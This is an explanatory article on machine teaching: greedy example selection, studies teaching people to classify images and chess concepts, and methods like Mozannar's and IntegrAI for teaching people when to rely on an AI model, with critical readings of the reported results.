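Each example eliminates some wrong rules, and the teacher looks for the fewest examples that together eliminate all of them. Goldman and Kearns showed that this is equivalent to the set cover problem, for which no known fast method always finds the best answer. A greedy teacher instead repeatedly picks the example that eliminates the most remaining wrong rules.

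Greedy selection can go badly wrong in some problems, but it comes with a guarantee if each example helps less the more the learner has already seen. Mathematicians call this property submodularity. If F measures the value of a set of examples, and every example in set A is also in set B, then for any further example x

F(A with x) − F(A) ≥ F(B with x) − F(B).

Ruling out wrong rules has diminishing returns. An example that rules out ten rules on its own may rule out only three if earlier examples have already ruled out the other seven, and it never rules out more than ten.

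To derive the guarantee, suppose that the best set of k examples has value F* and that extra examples never do harm. Adding all k of them to the greedy teacher's set at any stage would bring its value to at least F*. Because of diminishing returns, the gains from adding each one separately must sum to at least the remaining gap to F*, so at least one of them would close at least 1/k of the gap by itself. The greedy teacher picks the example with the largest gain, so every step closes at least that fraction. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of its original size, which is less than 37%. The greedy set of k examples therefore has at least 63% of the best set's value, and a greedy set three times as large has at least 95%.

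### Teaching people to sort images

Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014) applied this to people in *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, using Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher's 1978 analysis of greedy selection. Their learner holds one rule at a time and keeps it as long as the examples agree with it. When an example disagrees, the learner switches at random to another rule, and is less likely to pick rules that earlier examples contradicted.

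Every rule r starts with some weight. For an example x, r(x) is positive if the rule answers yes and negative if it answers no, and its size is the rule's confidence. The right answer, y, is +1 or −1. Each time a rule gets an example wrong, the model multiplies its weight by 1/(1 + exp(−α·r(x)·y)). With α at 2, the value the researchers used for teaching, a rule keeps 12% of its weight if it was wrong with a confidence of 1, and 45% if its confidence was 0.1. If α were infinite, the learner would permanently drop a rule after one contradiction, as in the classical theory.

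The drop in the learner's expected error, the obvious quantity to maximise, does not have diminishing returns. Suppose a learner gives the right rule a weight of 1% and splits the rest evenly between two wrong rules, each wrong on a different half of the cases. An example that eliminates one wrong rule shifts most of its weight to the other, so the expected error falls only from 49.5% to 49.0%. A second example that eliminates the other wrong rule then reduces the error to zero. Singla and colleagues therefore maximised a surrogate, the total weight the examples remove from wrong rules, with rules that make more errors counting for more. In this case, both examples contribute equally to the surrogate.

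They called the method STRICT and proved a bound on how many examples it needs. Let p be the weight the learner initially gives the right rule. To reach an expected error of ε, STRICT needs at most log(1/(pε)) times as many examples as the smallest set that reaches an error of pε/2. If p is 1/16 and ε is 10%, STRICT needs at most about five times as many examples as the smallest set that reaches an error of 0.3%. The bound is loose and holds only for learners who behave like the model.

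To use STRICT, a teacher also needs a list of rules that people might hold. The researchers tried three tasks and built the list differently for each:

- For drawings of two made-up insect species, they knew the features that mattered (the relative size and colour of the head) because they had designed the drawings.
- For butterflies and moths, they had 60 people label 160 photographs, then worked out which rule each person seemed to be following.
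- For an endangered woodpecker, they used 13 features that people had marked on the photographs, and assumed that learners would look at no more than two.

In all, 1,600 Mechanical Turk workers guessed the answer for each teaching image, saw the correct answer, and then classified new images without feedback. STRICT's lessons beat no teaching on every task. Their advantage over randomly chosen images was less certain (p = 0.05 for the insects and 0.07 for the woodpeckers). They also beat lessons designed for a learner who never keeps a contradicted rule (p = 0.05 and 0.002). Those lessons started with hard examples, while STRICT's moved from easy examples to harder ones, although it was not explicitly programmed to order them that way.

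The choice of images may matter less than how they are explained to the learner. Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, kept the same kind of learner model but also showed people which parts of each image mattered, using a heatmap from a neural network. Their method, EXPLAIN, favours images with compact, clear heatmaps. It also favours typical images, because STRICT tended to choose odd ones. People also seem to prefer typical images. *What Makes a Good Example?* (2026) compared selection strategies with people's own judgements and found that strategies favouring representative sets of examples matched best.

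Each lesson had 20 images followed by a test on 20 more, and about 40 people took each version of each lesson. The table gives average test accuracy in per cent.

| | Random images | Random images with heatmaps | STRICT | EXPLAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies (5 species) | 65 | 67 | 65 | 68 |
| Eye scans (3 diagnoses) | 51 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| Chinese characters (3) | 47 | 59 | 52 | 46 |
| Chinese characters, revised | – | – | 53 | 65 |

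Adding heatmaps to random images helped on all three tasks, by 2, 12 and 12 points. When people had heatmaps, choosing the images instead of showing random ones added 1 point for butterflies and 10 for eye scans, but took away 13 for Chinese characters. On the characters, EXPLAIN did no better than random images without explanations.

### When the learner model is wrong

Mac Aodha and colleagues traced the failure to the fourth image in the lesson. It showed the same character as the third but looked very different, and the vast majority of learners got it wrong. EXPLAIN had measured similarity using a neural network's features, which may not match what looks similar to people. The researchers had 51 people group the characters by appearance, built a new map of similarity from their answers, and rated the clarity of the heatmaps by hand. With both changes, EXPLAIN's score rose from 46% to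 65%, the best on that task.

The improvement may come more from the ratings than from the map, since STRICT, which doesn't use heatmaps, gained only one point from the new map. Luck may also explain part of it. Everyone taught by EXPLAIN saw the same 20 images, so one bad choice hurt the whole group, whereas each person in the random groups saw a different set.

An example from Zhu and colleagues shows how an error in the teacher's model of the learner changes what the learner concludes. A learner estimates the slope θ of a line from one example (x, y) as xy/(x² + λ). The larger λ is, the more the learner discounts the evidence. The teacher wants the learner to arrive at a slope of 1 and believes that λ is 1, so the teacher shows x = 1, y = 2, which should give 2/(1 + 1) = 1. If λ is really 2, the learner gets 2/(1 + 2) = 2/3 instead.

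The teacher in this example also exaggerated, because the true value at x = 1 is 1, not 2. Zhu and colleagues note that giving students false labels may raise ethical questions. An honest teacher is less able to compensate for a sceptical student. A student who knows what the teacher is assuming can correct for it, in this case by reading the 2 as a 3. There is evidence that children respond differently when they can tell that someone is trying to teach them.

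In a course for many people, even a teacher who knows exactly how each student learns cannot, in general, find one set of examples that teaches all of them perfectly. The teacher has to decide whether to choose examples for the average student or for the one who would do worst.

Some mistakes about learners do little damage. In Singla and colleagues' simulations, a teacher with the wrong value for α, the weight that learners give to contradictions, did as well as one with the right value, as long as the wrong value was between 1 and 5. A teacher with the wrong α misjudges how fast people learn. With the Chinese characters, the teacher was wrong about what people see, which is probably harder to make up for.

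A teacher can also test the learner during the lesson by asking for a prediction on a new case after a few examples, then using the answer to update its model of the learner. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) describes several such methods, as well as one in which a robot learner corrects its human teacher's mistaken beliefs about what the robot knows. STRICT and EXPLAIN did not test learners this way because each lesson was prepared in advance.

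*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) offers some evidence on how well one common learner model fits people. Participants watched simple simulated robots, such as a taxi that lost points for driving through mud, and then predicted what the robots would do in new settings. The lesson assumed that people reason backwards from a robot's route to the rewards that would make it the best route. Participants who reasoned this way made the best predictions, but others learned differently. Those who reasoned backwards may have done best because the lesson was designed for them, or because they were better at the task. Seeing wrong routes and explaining their own reasoning also helped participants remember how the robots behaved.

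### Machines as teachers

More recent projects use neural networks to plan or write the lesson. In *L-WISE* (2024), a network predicts how hard each training image will be to recognise. Learners begin with easy images that the network has altered to make the category clearer. The images get harder and the alterations get weaker over the session. People trained this way were more accurate on unaltered images and finished their training sooner.

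A language model's rating of a lesson seems to be a poor substitute for testing the lesson on people. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people to find a fault in an electrical circuit by always choosing the test that splits the remaining possible faults most evenly, much like the halving strategy for finding a cut. One group worked from examples alone, another also had explanations written by language models, and a third had short explanations written by experts. Language models acting as judges had rated the machine-written explanations above hand-written templates, but in the trial those explanations gave people no advantage over learning from examples alone. The expert explanations helped only people who had started out stronger. Ai and colleagues suspect that the machine-written explanations were too complex for the task.

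In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach chess world champions ideas that AlphaZero had found and people had not. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers compared the lines of play it chose with inferior ones it had considered, and searched its internal activity for directions that consistently separated the two. They treated each direction as a candidate concept, and made puzzles from positions where that concept guided AlphaZero's choice.

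The researchers then had to decide which concepts were worth teaching to grandmasters. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on the puzzles for each concept and checked whether it got better at new puzzles of the same kind. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games explained them too well.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each worked on three or four concepts. They tried about four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles. Nobody named the concepts or explained them in words. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreated it to that square, because the moved pawn made a later queen sacrifice work.

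| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

A solution counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But if the 13 concepts count as independent observations, this mix of rises, ties and falls implies a standard error of at least 0.32, so the gain is less certain than reported, though it probably isn't due to chance.

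It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may only have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. They think players this experienced are less open to such prompting, but every grandmaster saw the solutions, so there was no comparison group to test this. The weaker AlphaZero was also an unusual stand-in for a human learner, because it could show only that a network built like the teacher could learn a concept from examples.

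## Teaching people when to rely on a model with selected examples

The lessons on butterflies, eye scans and chess taught people to do a task better. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag also used machine teaching, but to choose examples that show people when to use a model's answer and when to ignore it. To do this, they first had to model how one example changes a person's reliance on the AI.

### How the learner decides

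In their model, a person starts with a habit, such as using the AI whenever they feel unsure. Each teaching example overrides the habit for similar cases. If a driver who normally ignores a traffic-light detector sees it succeed on a bright motorway, they would start using it on bright motorways and keep ignoring it everywhere else.

A lesson i has three parts: an example xᵢ, the better decision qᵢ for that example (1 for using the model, 0 for the person), and a threshold γᵢ. K(x, xᵢ) measures how similar a new case x is to the example, and the lesson applies to x if K(x, xᵢ) is greater than γᵢ. If q₀ is the person's habit, the rule they follow is

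q(x) = q₀(x) if no lesson applies to x;

otherwise q(x) = 1 if Σ K(x, xᵢ)·qᵢ > ½ Σ K(x, xᵢ), and 0 if not,

where the sums cover only the lessons that apply. This is a vote weighted by similarity. Suppose three lessons apply to a new road image. One favours the AI and has a similarity of 0.9, while the other two favour the person and have similarities of 0.6 and 0.5. The person wins the vote by 1.1 to 0.9, even though the closest example pointed the other way. (The researchers call γ a radius, but because it is a threshold on similarity, a higher γ makes the region smaller.)

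The idea comes from cognitive science research suggesting that people make complex decisions by recalling similar past ones. Machine-learning researchers call this a nearest-neighbour rule. The usual version doesn't account for what a person believed beforehand, so Mozannar and his co-authors added the habit to represent it.

Vafa and colleagues found that what people saw on one question rarely changed their expectations on unrelated ones, which fits the model. But wrong answers influenced people more than right ones, whereas the vote treats successes and failures alike.

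The model also leaves out forgetting. *CoAX* (2026), which models how people use explanations of AI, also has people recall similar examples, but it multiplies each example's weight by t^−λ, where t is the time since they saw it. If λ is 0.5, an example from 100 minutes ago counts a tenth as much as one from a minute ago. Forgetting would matter if people took a course days or weeks before using the AI.

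To plan lessons, the teacher needs to estimate how often the person errs on each kind of case, when the person tends to rely on the AI, and which cases the person sees as similar. Mozannar and his co-authors suggest estimating the error rates from past decisions. The teacher can test for habits of reliance, or guess that people turn to the AI when they are likely to err. To estimate similarity, they suggest using embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent images or texts.

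Similarity is the hardest of these to get right, as the lesson on Chinese characters showed. Vafa and colleagues tried to predict which pairs of questions would change people's minds about a model. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, a predictor using ready-made embeddings picked the right one 68% of the time. A predictor that used only whether the first answer was correct and whether the questions came from the same subject was right 69% of the time. BERT, after training on people's judgements, was right 81% of the time. Ready-made embeddings may therefore capture little about how people generalise beyond the subject of a question, though they could be enough for lessons about subjects.

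### Choosing an example and a region

The teaching algorithm starts with a set of cases that the model did not train on and labels each by whether the model or the person has the lower expected loss, and so which to rely on. It then adds lessons one at a time. At each step, it tries every case as the example, paired with every region around it whose edge passes through another case in the set. It predicts how the learner would behave after each possible lesson and adds the one that reduces the team's loss the most. With 1,000 cases, each step compares about a million combinations.

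The algorithm chooses examples that correct a person's habits, so a model failure isn't automatically worth teaching. If a driver already ignores the detector at night, another night-time failure would teach them nothing useful. If they also tend to ignore it by day, an example of it succeeding in daylight would be more useful.

A consistency constraint requires at least a share α of the cases in a region to have the same better decision as the example. If the person should answer nine of the ten images in a region, the algorithm can use that region only when α is 0.9 or below. When α is 0 there is no constraint, so the algorithm can choose large regions where the lesson is often wrong, as long as the lesson does more good than harm overall.

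Full consistency makes it possible to prove how good the greedy choice is. When α is 1, a lesson gives the better decision for every case in its region, and overlapping lessons can't disagree about the cases they share. Adding a lesson therefore never makes things worse, and a case that an earlier lesson already covers gains nothing from a new one. These are the diminishing returns that the 63% guarantee for greedy selection requires. Let L(prior) be the team's loss with no lessons, L(chosen) its loss after the greedy course, and L(best) its loss after the best possible course of the same length. The guarantee says that

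L(prior) − L(chosen) ≥ (1 − 1/e)·(L(prior) − L(best)),

which rearranges to

L(chosen) ≤ (1 − 1/e)·L(best) + (1/e)·L(prior).

The bound is a weighted average of the best result, with a weight of about 0.63, and the result without teaching, with a weight of 1/e, or about 0.37. If a driver who never uses the detector gets 18% of road images wrong, and the best course would reduce that to 9%, the greedy course reduces it to 12.3% or lower. Finding the best course is probably impractical, because the researchers proved that a more general version of the problem is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a fast method that always solves it.

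The bound doesn't hold when α is below 1, because a lesson can then replace a good habit with a bad decision for some of the cases in its region. It also holds only for a learner who applies each lesson to exactly the region the algorithm assigned to it. A real person decides for themselves how far to generalise, and the teacher can't see what they decided.

Full consistency is also hard to achieve with a real model. The road detector in the earlier example fails on 30 of the 600 daytime images, and the person gets most of those right. If the teacher marks each image according to who got it right, no fully consistent region can contain all the daytime images. The teacher must either use smaller regions, which means more lessons, or lower α and give up the guarantee.

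### The four steps of a lesson

Much of the teaching method is designed to get the person to draw the intended region. Mozannar and his co-authors tested it on questions about short passages, from a collection called HotpotQA. Each question requires combining facts from two paragraphs. In one example, the paragraphs describe two plant groups, *Nothoscordum* and *Callirhoe*, and the task is to say which is native to more continents.

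The learner first highlights the answer in the passage or presses a button to let the AI answer. They then see the correct answer and the AI's answer.

In the third step, they see two cases that mark out the region. One is the least similar case still inside it, and the other is a case at its edge where the opposite decision is better. For the plants, the case inside is a question about citrus fruit and citric acid, which the AI gets wrong, and the case at the edge is about an aquifer in Nebraska, which it gets right. They read that the AI is wrong on examples as similar as the first and right on less similar ones. They also see ten words typical of the region, such as "flowering", "shrubs" and "genus". The words come from LIME, a method that estimates how much each word in a text influenced a model's answer.

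Finally, the learner writes a rule in their own words. In the example, the rule is "AI is bad at chemistry and flowers, but not on geology or geography." The rules stay on the screen during the test that follows, so the learner doesn't have to memorise them.

### Tests on simulated learners

The researchers first tried the selection method on simulated people who learn as the model assumes. They grouped the HotpotQA passages into 15 topics and gave the AI and the person a random error rate on each. They concentrated on learners with bad habits, who have the most to gain from teaching. These learners were either less accurate than the AI but rarely used it, or more accurate but used it too much.

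For the second kind of learner, the greedy method with full consistency did much better than examples chosen at random, with LIME, or to be typical of the data. It also did better than examples chosen to best help a learner predict the AI's errors, which suggests that a course should account for the person's abilities and habits as well as where the AI makes errors. Without the consistency constraint, the method needed fewer lessons but had a smaller advantage over the alternatives.

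The table shows how much the teacher's knowledge mattered after 30 lessons chosen without the constraint. It compares the learner's accuracy with that of an oracle that knows both error rates on every topic and always picks the lower one. This oracle is a fairer standard than the one that can tell whether a particular answer is right.

| Condition | Points below the oracle |
|---|---|
| Teacher knows the person's errors and habits | 6.4 |
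| Teacher doesn't know the person's habits | 6.9 |
| Person draws regions imprecisely | 9.7 |
| Teacher doesn't know the person's errors | 13.5 |
| Teacher knows neither, and person draws regions imprecisely | 15.1 |
| No lessons | 16.7 |
| Person never uses the AI | 19.8 |

When the teacher had full knowledge, the lessons closed about 10 of the 16.7 points between an untaught learner and the oracle. When the teacher had to replace the person's errors with coin flips, they closed only about 3. A teacher who doesn't know where a person is weak can't tell which of the AI's successes would help them. Rough estimates are enough, though. In a separate test, error rates off by as much as 25 percentage points caused no noticeable loss. Not knowing the person's habits reduced the gain by only half a point.

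In another simulation, the AI was a real image classifier, and the simulated expert was perfect on six kinds of image but guessed on the other four. Four lessons raised the team's accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%. These simulated learners are built to follow the assumed model of learning, so the simulations test how well the algorithm chooses examples, but not whether people learn this way. In the HotpotQA simulation, the researchers had defined the topics using passage embeddings, and the simulated readers also used such embeddings to judge similarity, which made the AI's weak areas easy to mark out with regions.

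### The experiment with people

The researchers had planned to consider a leading HotpotQA model for the experiment with people, but they found only a few small error regions when they analysed its mistakes. They therefore simulated an AI that was either always right or always wrong on each of 11 topics. This let them check whether people had learned the correct rule, but it also made the rule unusually simple, because the topic alone determined whether the AI was right.

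The researchers recruited 150 US workers on Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned 50 to each of three groups. All the workers answered 15 test questions without feedback, and the AI was right on 7 and wrong on 8. The researchers had removed a sentence of supporting evidence from each passage to make the task harder, so some questions may have been impossible to answer with certainty.

- One group took nine lessons with all four steps. Their examples came from the greedy algorithm with α at 1, which had no information about the workers' errors or habits.
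- A second group had lessons based on LIME. They answered nine questions that LIME had selected, with feedback and highlighted words, and wrote down a rule for each. They then looked at nine more examples without answering them. They saw no contrasting cases and no list of words typical of a region.
- A third group had no lessons but could see the AI's answer to each test question before deciding whether to use it. The two taught groups could not see it, so they had to rely on what they had learned about the AI.

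The first three rows below show F1 scores, which in this task measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one. The last two rows are calculated from the others. The AI alone scored 46.7%, which is 7 out of 15, so its wrong answers must have earned no partial credit. The score on answers taken from the AI is therefore the share that were right.

| | Selected examples | LIME lessons | No lessons, AI's answer visible |
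|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Answers taken from the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| People's own answers | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions left to the AI | 55% | 45% | 49% |
| Used the AI when it was right | 60% | 47% | 61% |
| Used the AI when it was wrong | 51% | 44% | 39% |

People taught with selected examples scored about the same overall as untaught people who could see the AI's answers. But the taught group may have been no better than chance at choosing when to use the AI. It was right on 50.7% of the questions they used it for, with a margin of error of 4.7 points, and would have been right on 46.7% if they had pressed the AI button at random. They used the AI on about half of the questions it got wrong, compared with 39% in the untaught group. These results don't support Mozannar's conclusion, in MIT News' *When should someone trust an AI assistant's predictions?*,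 that the taught group could simulate the AI's answers as well as if they had seen them.

The untaught group had an advantage in making that choice. As the researchers point out, someone who had worked out an answer could see that the AI agreed and press the button to save highlighting it. Answers on which a person and the AI agree are more likely to be right. But this habit would also have left the untaught group to answer more of the difficult questions themselves, which would have lowered the score on their own answers. This could partly explain the taught group's ten-point lead on that score, which the researchers take as evidence that teaching helps people recognise when they can do better than the AI.

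The two groups differed both in teaching and in what they saw during the test, so their equal scores could mean that teaching helps as much as seeing the AI's answers, or that neither helps. An untaught group that couldn't see the AI's answers would have settled this. The researchers also didn't measure how well people do alone, so the experiment can't show complementarity. Every group outscored the AI, but people without any AI might have too.

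The comparison with LIME is fairer, since both groups practised on nine questions and neither could see the AI's answers in the test. The group taught with selected examples scored 5.3 points higher overall and about 11 points higher on people's own answers, which practice alone can't explain. The published margins imply that the overall difference is between about 0.5 and 10 points. But those margins are about the size one would expect if all 750 answers in a group were independent. Each person gave 15 of those answers, so the real margins are probably wider.

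The LIME comparison also can't show whether the algorithm chose better examples. MIT News says the second group missed the contrasting cases, but that group's examples also came from a different method, and it had no list of topic words. Any of these differences could have caused the gap.

### Who learned the right lessons

To see what people had learned, the researchers read each person's rules without knowing anyone's test scores. A correct rule had to name the topic on which the AI was good or bad. Of the 50 people taught with selected examples, 25 wrote correct rules. Another 14 wrote about types of question or answer, or made the topic too broad or too narrow, for instance by writing that the AI was good at "people" when it was good at musicians. The remaining 11 wrote rules that made no sense. In the LIME group, only 14 of 50 wrote correct rules, a statistically significant difference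 (p = 0.02).

This is probably the best evidence in the study that the method works, because it compares randomly assigned groups on what the lessons were trying to teach. But the first group had a lot of help from the screen, which showed whether the AI was right or wrong on similar cases and listed words for them to use in describing the theme. Even so, only half of them succeeded, which suggests that people find it hard to extract even a simple rule from examples.

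The 25 people with correct rules scored 62.8 on the test, the other 25 scored 53.5, and the untaught group scored 57.6. Mozannar told MIT News that when teaching succeeds, people "are able to do better than if you actually gave them the answer". But the researchers couldn't randomly assign who learned the right lesson. Those who did may have been more careful readers, who would have scored well on these passages without teaching. The untaught group surely had careful readers too, but its average also includes less careful ones.

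The scores offer some support for this explanation. People with correct rules used the AI on about 47% of the questions it got wrong and 61% of those it got right, compared with 55% and 63% for people with incorrect rules. If both halves had been equally good at answering questions themselves, that difference in reliance would have accounted for about 3 of the 9 points. The rest came from the quality of their own answers, which scored 73.9 for people with correct rules and 60.6 for the others. Some of that gap could also be because people with correct rules kept more of the questions they could answer. Without a test before the lessons, we can't separate this effect from a difference in ability. In the LIME group, the 14 people with correct rules scored 56.5, slightly below the average for people who had no lessons at all.

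The teaching method's later reputation rests partly on the more favourable comparisons. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it improves performance by 5%. That is about the gap between the taught group and the LIME group, or between the people with correct rules and the untaught group. The gap between everyone who took the lessons and everyone who didn't was 0.6 points.

### Why people didn't follow their own rules

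People who had written correct rules and could see them on the screen still used the AI on nearly half of the questions it was bound to get wrong. Mozannar told MIT News that the researchers didn't know why. Following the rules perfectly would have improved their scores. Someone who relied on the AI for all 7 questions it got right and scored 60 on the other 8 would have scored 79 overall.

One possible reason is that they couldn't answer the question themselves. A person who knows the AI is bad at flowers, but has no idea which plant grows on more continents, loses nothing by pressing the button and saves time. Another possible reason is that they didn't recognise the topic, since a passage about oranges could count as food, plants or chemistry.

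Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, argue that a team's accuracy is a poor measure of teaching, because it can stay the same even when people have learned to recognise where a model fails, if they can't solve those cases either. They propose asking people directly whether the model will get a question right. Mozannar and his co-authors recorded when people pressed the button, but a press doesn't show whether someone expected the AI to be right or had given up. The people they taught may therefore have known more about the AI than their choices suggest.

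### Real models

An AI that always fails on some topics and never on others is a favourable test for this kind of teaching. People can't do worse by using the AI where it is always right or ignoring it where it is always wrong, so the teacher can work out the better decision without knowing anything about the person. If a model is right 60% of the time on night images, the better decision depends on the person's own accuracy. In the simulations, not knowing that accuracy reduced performance the most.

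Mozannar, Lee and colleagues later tried the greedy algorithm on four real models, without a consistency constraint. They calculated how often a team would be wrong if it followed the algorithm's ten regions perfectly, and compared that error rate with the one for regions from k-means, a standard method that groups similar cases regardless of who gets them wrong.

| Task | Greedy regions: team error | K-means regions: team error |
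|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights in road images | 18.9% | 19.0% |
| Exam questions | 46.1% | 45.3% |
| Sentiment of short texts | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| People in photographs | 23.8% | 23.2% |

The greedy algorithm had no real advantage on any of the four. It also did badly at finding error regions that the researchers had planted in simulated data, scoring between 0.01 and 0.04 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect match. The algorithm is designed to correct people's habits, but these tests assumed that people begin by using the AI at random, so there were no habits to correct. Still, its success in the first simulations seems to have depended a lot on the AI failing on neatly defined topics.

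Mozannar, Lee and colleagues also changed the teaching in the follow-up. They had a language model write the descriptions of the regions instead because, they say, half the learners had failed to describe them correctly. They told people the AI's overall accuracy at the start and repeated the lessons that people had got wrong.

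## Finding a model's weak areas automatically and teaching them in words

The simulated AI in the example-based study failed on whole topics. Real models' mistakes rarely divide so clearly by topic, so someone must first find the weak areas, and reading thousands of mistakes is slow. For their 2023 follow-up, Mozannar and colleagues built IntegrAI, a system that finds weak areas automatically. It searches past cases for regions where people should change how they use the AI, and a language model then describes each region in a sentence.

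### Searching for groups of errors

Researchers had already written programs that search for error regions, which they usually call slices or blindspots. A region is useful if the model does badly there and the cases share something a person would recognise. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of models that look for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Such a model can learn to rely on the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and miss collapsed lungs in patients who don't have one. Any doctor would understand "patients without a chest drain", but hospital records may not list who has a drain, so a program has to find the group from the images.

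Domino first converts each case into an embedding, a list of numbers, using a network trained on images paired with text. The network gives a picture of a dog and the word "dog" similar embeddings. Domino then groups cases that have similar embeddings and tend to share the same true answer and the same model answer, so one group might consist mostly of collapsed lungs that the model missed. To name a group, it subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class from the group's own average, which leaves what is distinctive about the group. It then picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the result.

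Domino was tested on 1,235 problems in which the model's weak areas were known because they had been created deliberately, for instance by making one kind of case rare in the training data or by mislabelling some of its examples. Domino found only 36% of the weak areas, though that was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and it produced the exact name in about 35% of the problems.

People can also misread what such a program finds. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 photographs and asked them to describe where an object detector was failing. The researchers then found other photographs that fitted each description, and counted a description as correct if the detector's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 points below its usual accuracy for that object. Descriptions were correct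 73% of the time for groups found by Domino, 49% for groups found by PlaneSpot, which Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, and 35% for groups of randomly chosen mistakes. Only the difference between Domino and the random mistakes was statistically significant.

Descriptions that fitted their groups well were no more likely to be correct. Those that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a group were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the two programs' groups. The way the programs choose photographs may explain this. If a program shows a group of missed stop signs, all in snow, a reader will conclude that the detector fails in snow, but the program may have left out snowy signs that the detector spotted. Three students described each group, and all three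 gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups. Anyone who plans to teach a weak area should therefore check the description on new cases that fit it.

### How IntegrAI chooses a region

Domino looks for cases the model gets wrong, whereas IntegrAI looks for cases where people would do better by acting differently. IntegrAI therefore needs data on people as well as on the model. For the road images, 25 people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs, first alone and then with a detector's help. The researchers recorded whether people were right on their own and whether they pressed a button to use the detector's answer.

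This gave them both facts for 400 images. They then trained a statistical model on those images to estimate the same two facts for thousands of others, so most of IntegrAI's data about people was estimated from a small sample. The researchers adjusted the estimates until the overall rates matched, but the estimates could still be wrong for particular kinds of images. In simulations of the earlier method, rough estimates of people's errors were good enough, so any inaccuracy may not matter much.

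IntegrAI represents each image by a list of numbers z, made up of the image's embedding and the AI's answer. A region has a centre c, a radius γ and a weight w for each number in the list. It contains every image for which

√(Σ wⱼ²·(zⱼ − cⱼ)²) < γ.

The larger a weight, the more a difference in that number counts. The earlier greedy algorithm had to centre each region on an actual case and use one fixed measure of similarity, but IntegrAI can put the centre anywhere and learns the weights. Because the list includes the AI's answer, a region can also be limited to, say, night images on which the detector reports no traffic light. (Here γ is a distance, so a larger γ makes the region larger.)

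Each region comes with a decision, q = 1 for using the AI or q = 0 for ignoring it. The value of the region is its gain:

G = (errors in the region under people's present habits) − (errors in the region under the new decision).

Suppose a driver always uses the detector on the 1,000 road images from the first section. Learning to ignore it at night would reduce errors on the night images from 160 to 60, a gain of 100. A lesson about using it by day would gain nothing, because the driver already does. For a driver who never uses the detector, the night lesson would gain nothing, and the day lesson would reduce errors on the day images from 120 to 30, a gain of 90.

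A region with a large gain can still be useless for teaching, so IntegrAI also limits which regions it accepts. A region must not be so small that people will rarely meet it, or so large that it has no clear theme. A minimum share of its cases must call for the same decision, and its gain over the regions already chosen must reach a set minimum. In one set of tests, a region had to contain between 1% and 20% of all cases, at least 80% of the region's cases had to call for the same decision, and the gain had to be at least 2.

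An image is either in a region or not, so moving the region's centre slightly usually changes nothing, and standard training methods then can't determine which way to move it. IntegrAI therefore replaces the region's sharp edge with a gradual one during the search. It also turns the limits into penalties. It looks for the best region in which to use the AI and the best in which to ignore it, keeps whichever gains more, and then starts on the next region. Where regions overlap, IntegrAI takes a vote among them, as the earlier method does, but gives each region equal weight.

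Mozannar and colleagues compared IntegrAI with Domino on the same four real models as the greedy algorithm, again assuming the team followed ten regions perfectly.

| Task | IntegrAI: team error | Domino: team error |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights in road images | 17.8% | 18.9% |
| Exam questions | 45.3% | 48.1% |
| Sentiment of short texts | 20.2% | 20.0% |
| People in photographs | 22.6% | 22.7% |

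IntegrAI did better on the first two tasks and about the same on the others, though k-means grouping did just as well on the exam questions. Both programs were poor at recovering the planted regions in simulated data. IntegrAI scored between 0.02 and 0.17, and Domino between 0.04 and 0.11, where 1 is a perfect match.

In the table's comparison, IntegrAI had little chance to benefit from knowing about people. Three of the four tasks simulated the person with a rule that was equally likely to be right on every case, so there were no human weak spots to find. The simulated person was wrong on 20% of the road images, so following IntegrAI's regions perfectly would have removed only about 2 points of error.

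### Putting a region into words

To describe a region, IntegrAI needs a caption for each case, which can come from a captioning program or existing labels. It gives a language model 15 captions from inside the region and 5 from outside, and prompts it to write a short summary that distinguishes the two groups. It then finds two counterexamples, the case outside the region that best fits the summary and the case inside that fits it worst. It adds their captions to the lists and prompts the model for a new summary.

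One region consisted of highways at night with no cars. The first summary covered the highway, the night and the weather but left out the lack of cars, because the captions mentioned cars only when they were present. IntegrAI then found two counterexamples: a city street at night with many cars, outside the region, and a highway on a clear night, inside it. The next summary contrasted clear highways with busy city streets. After another round, the summary described "a clear and uncongested highway during the night", which is close to what the region contained.

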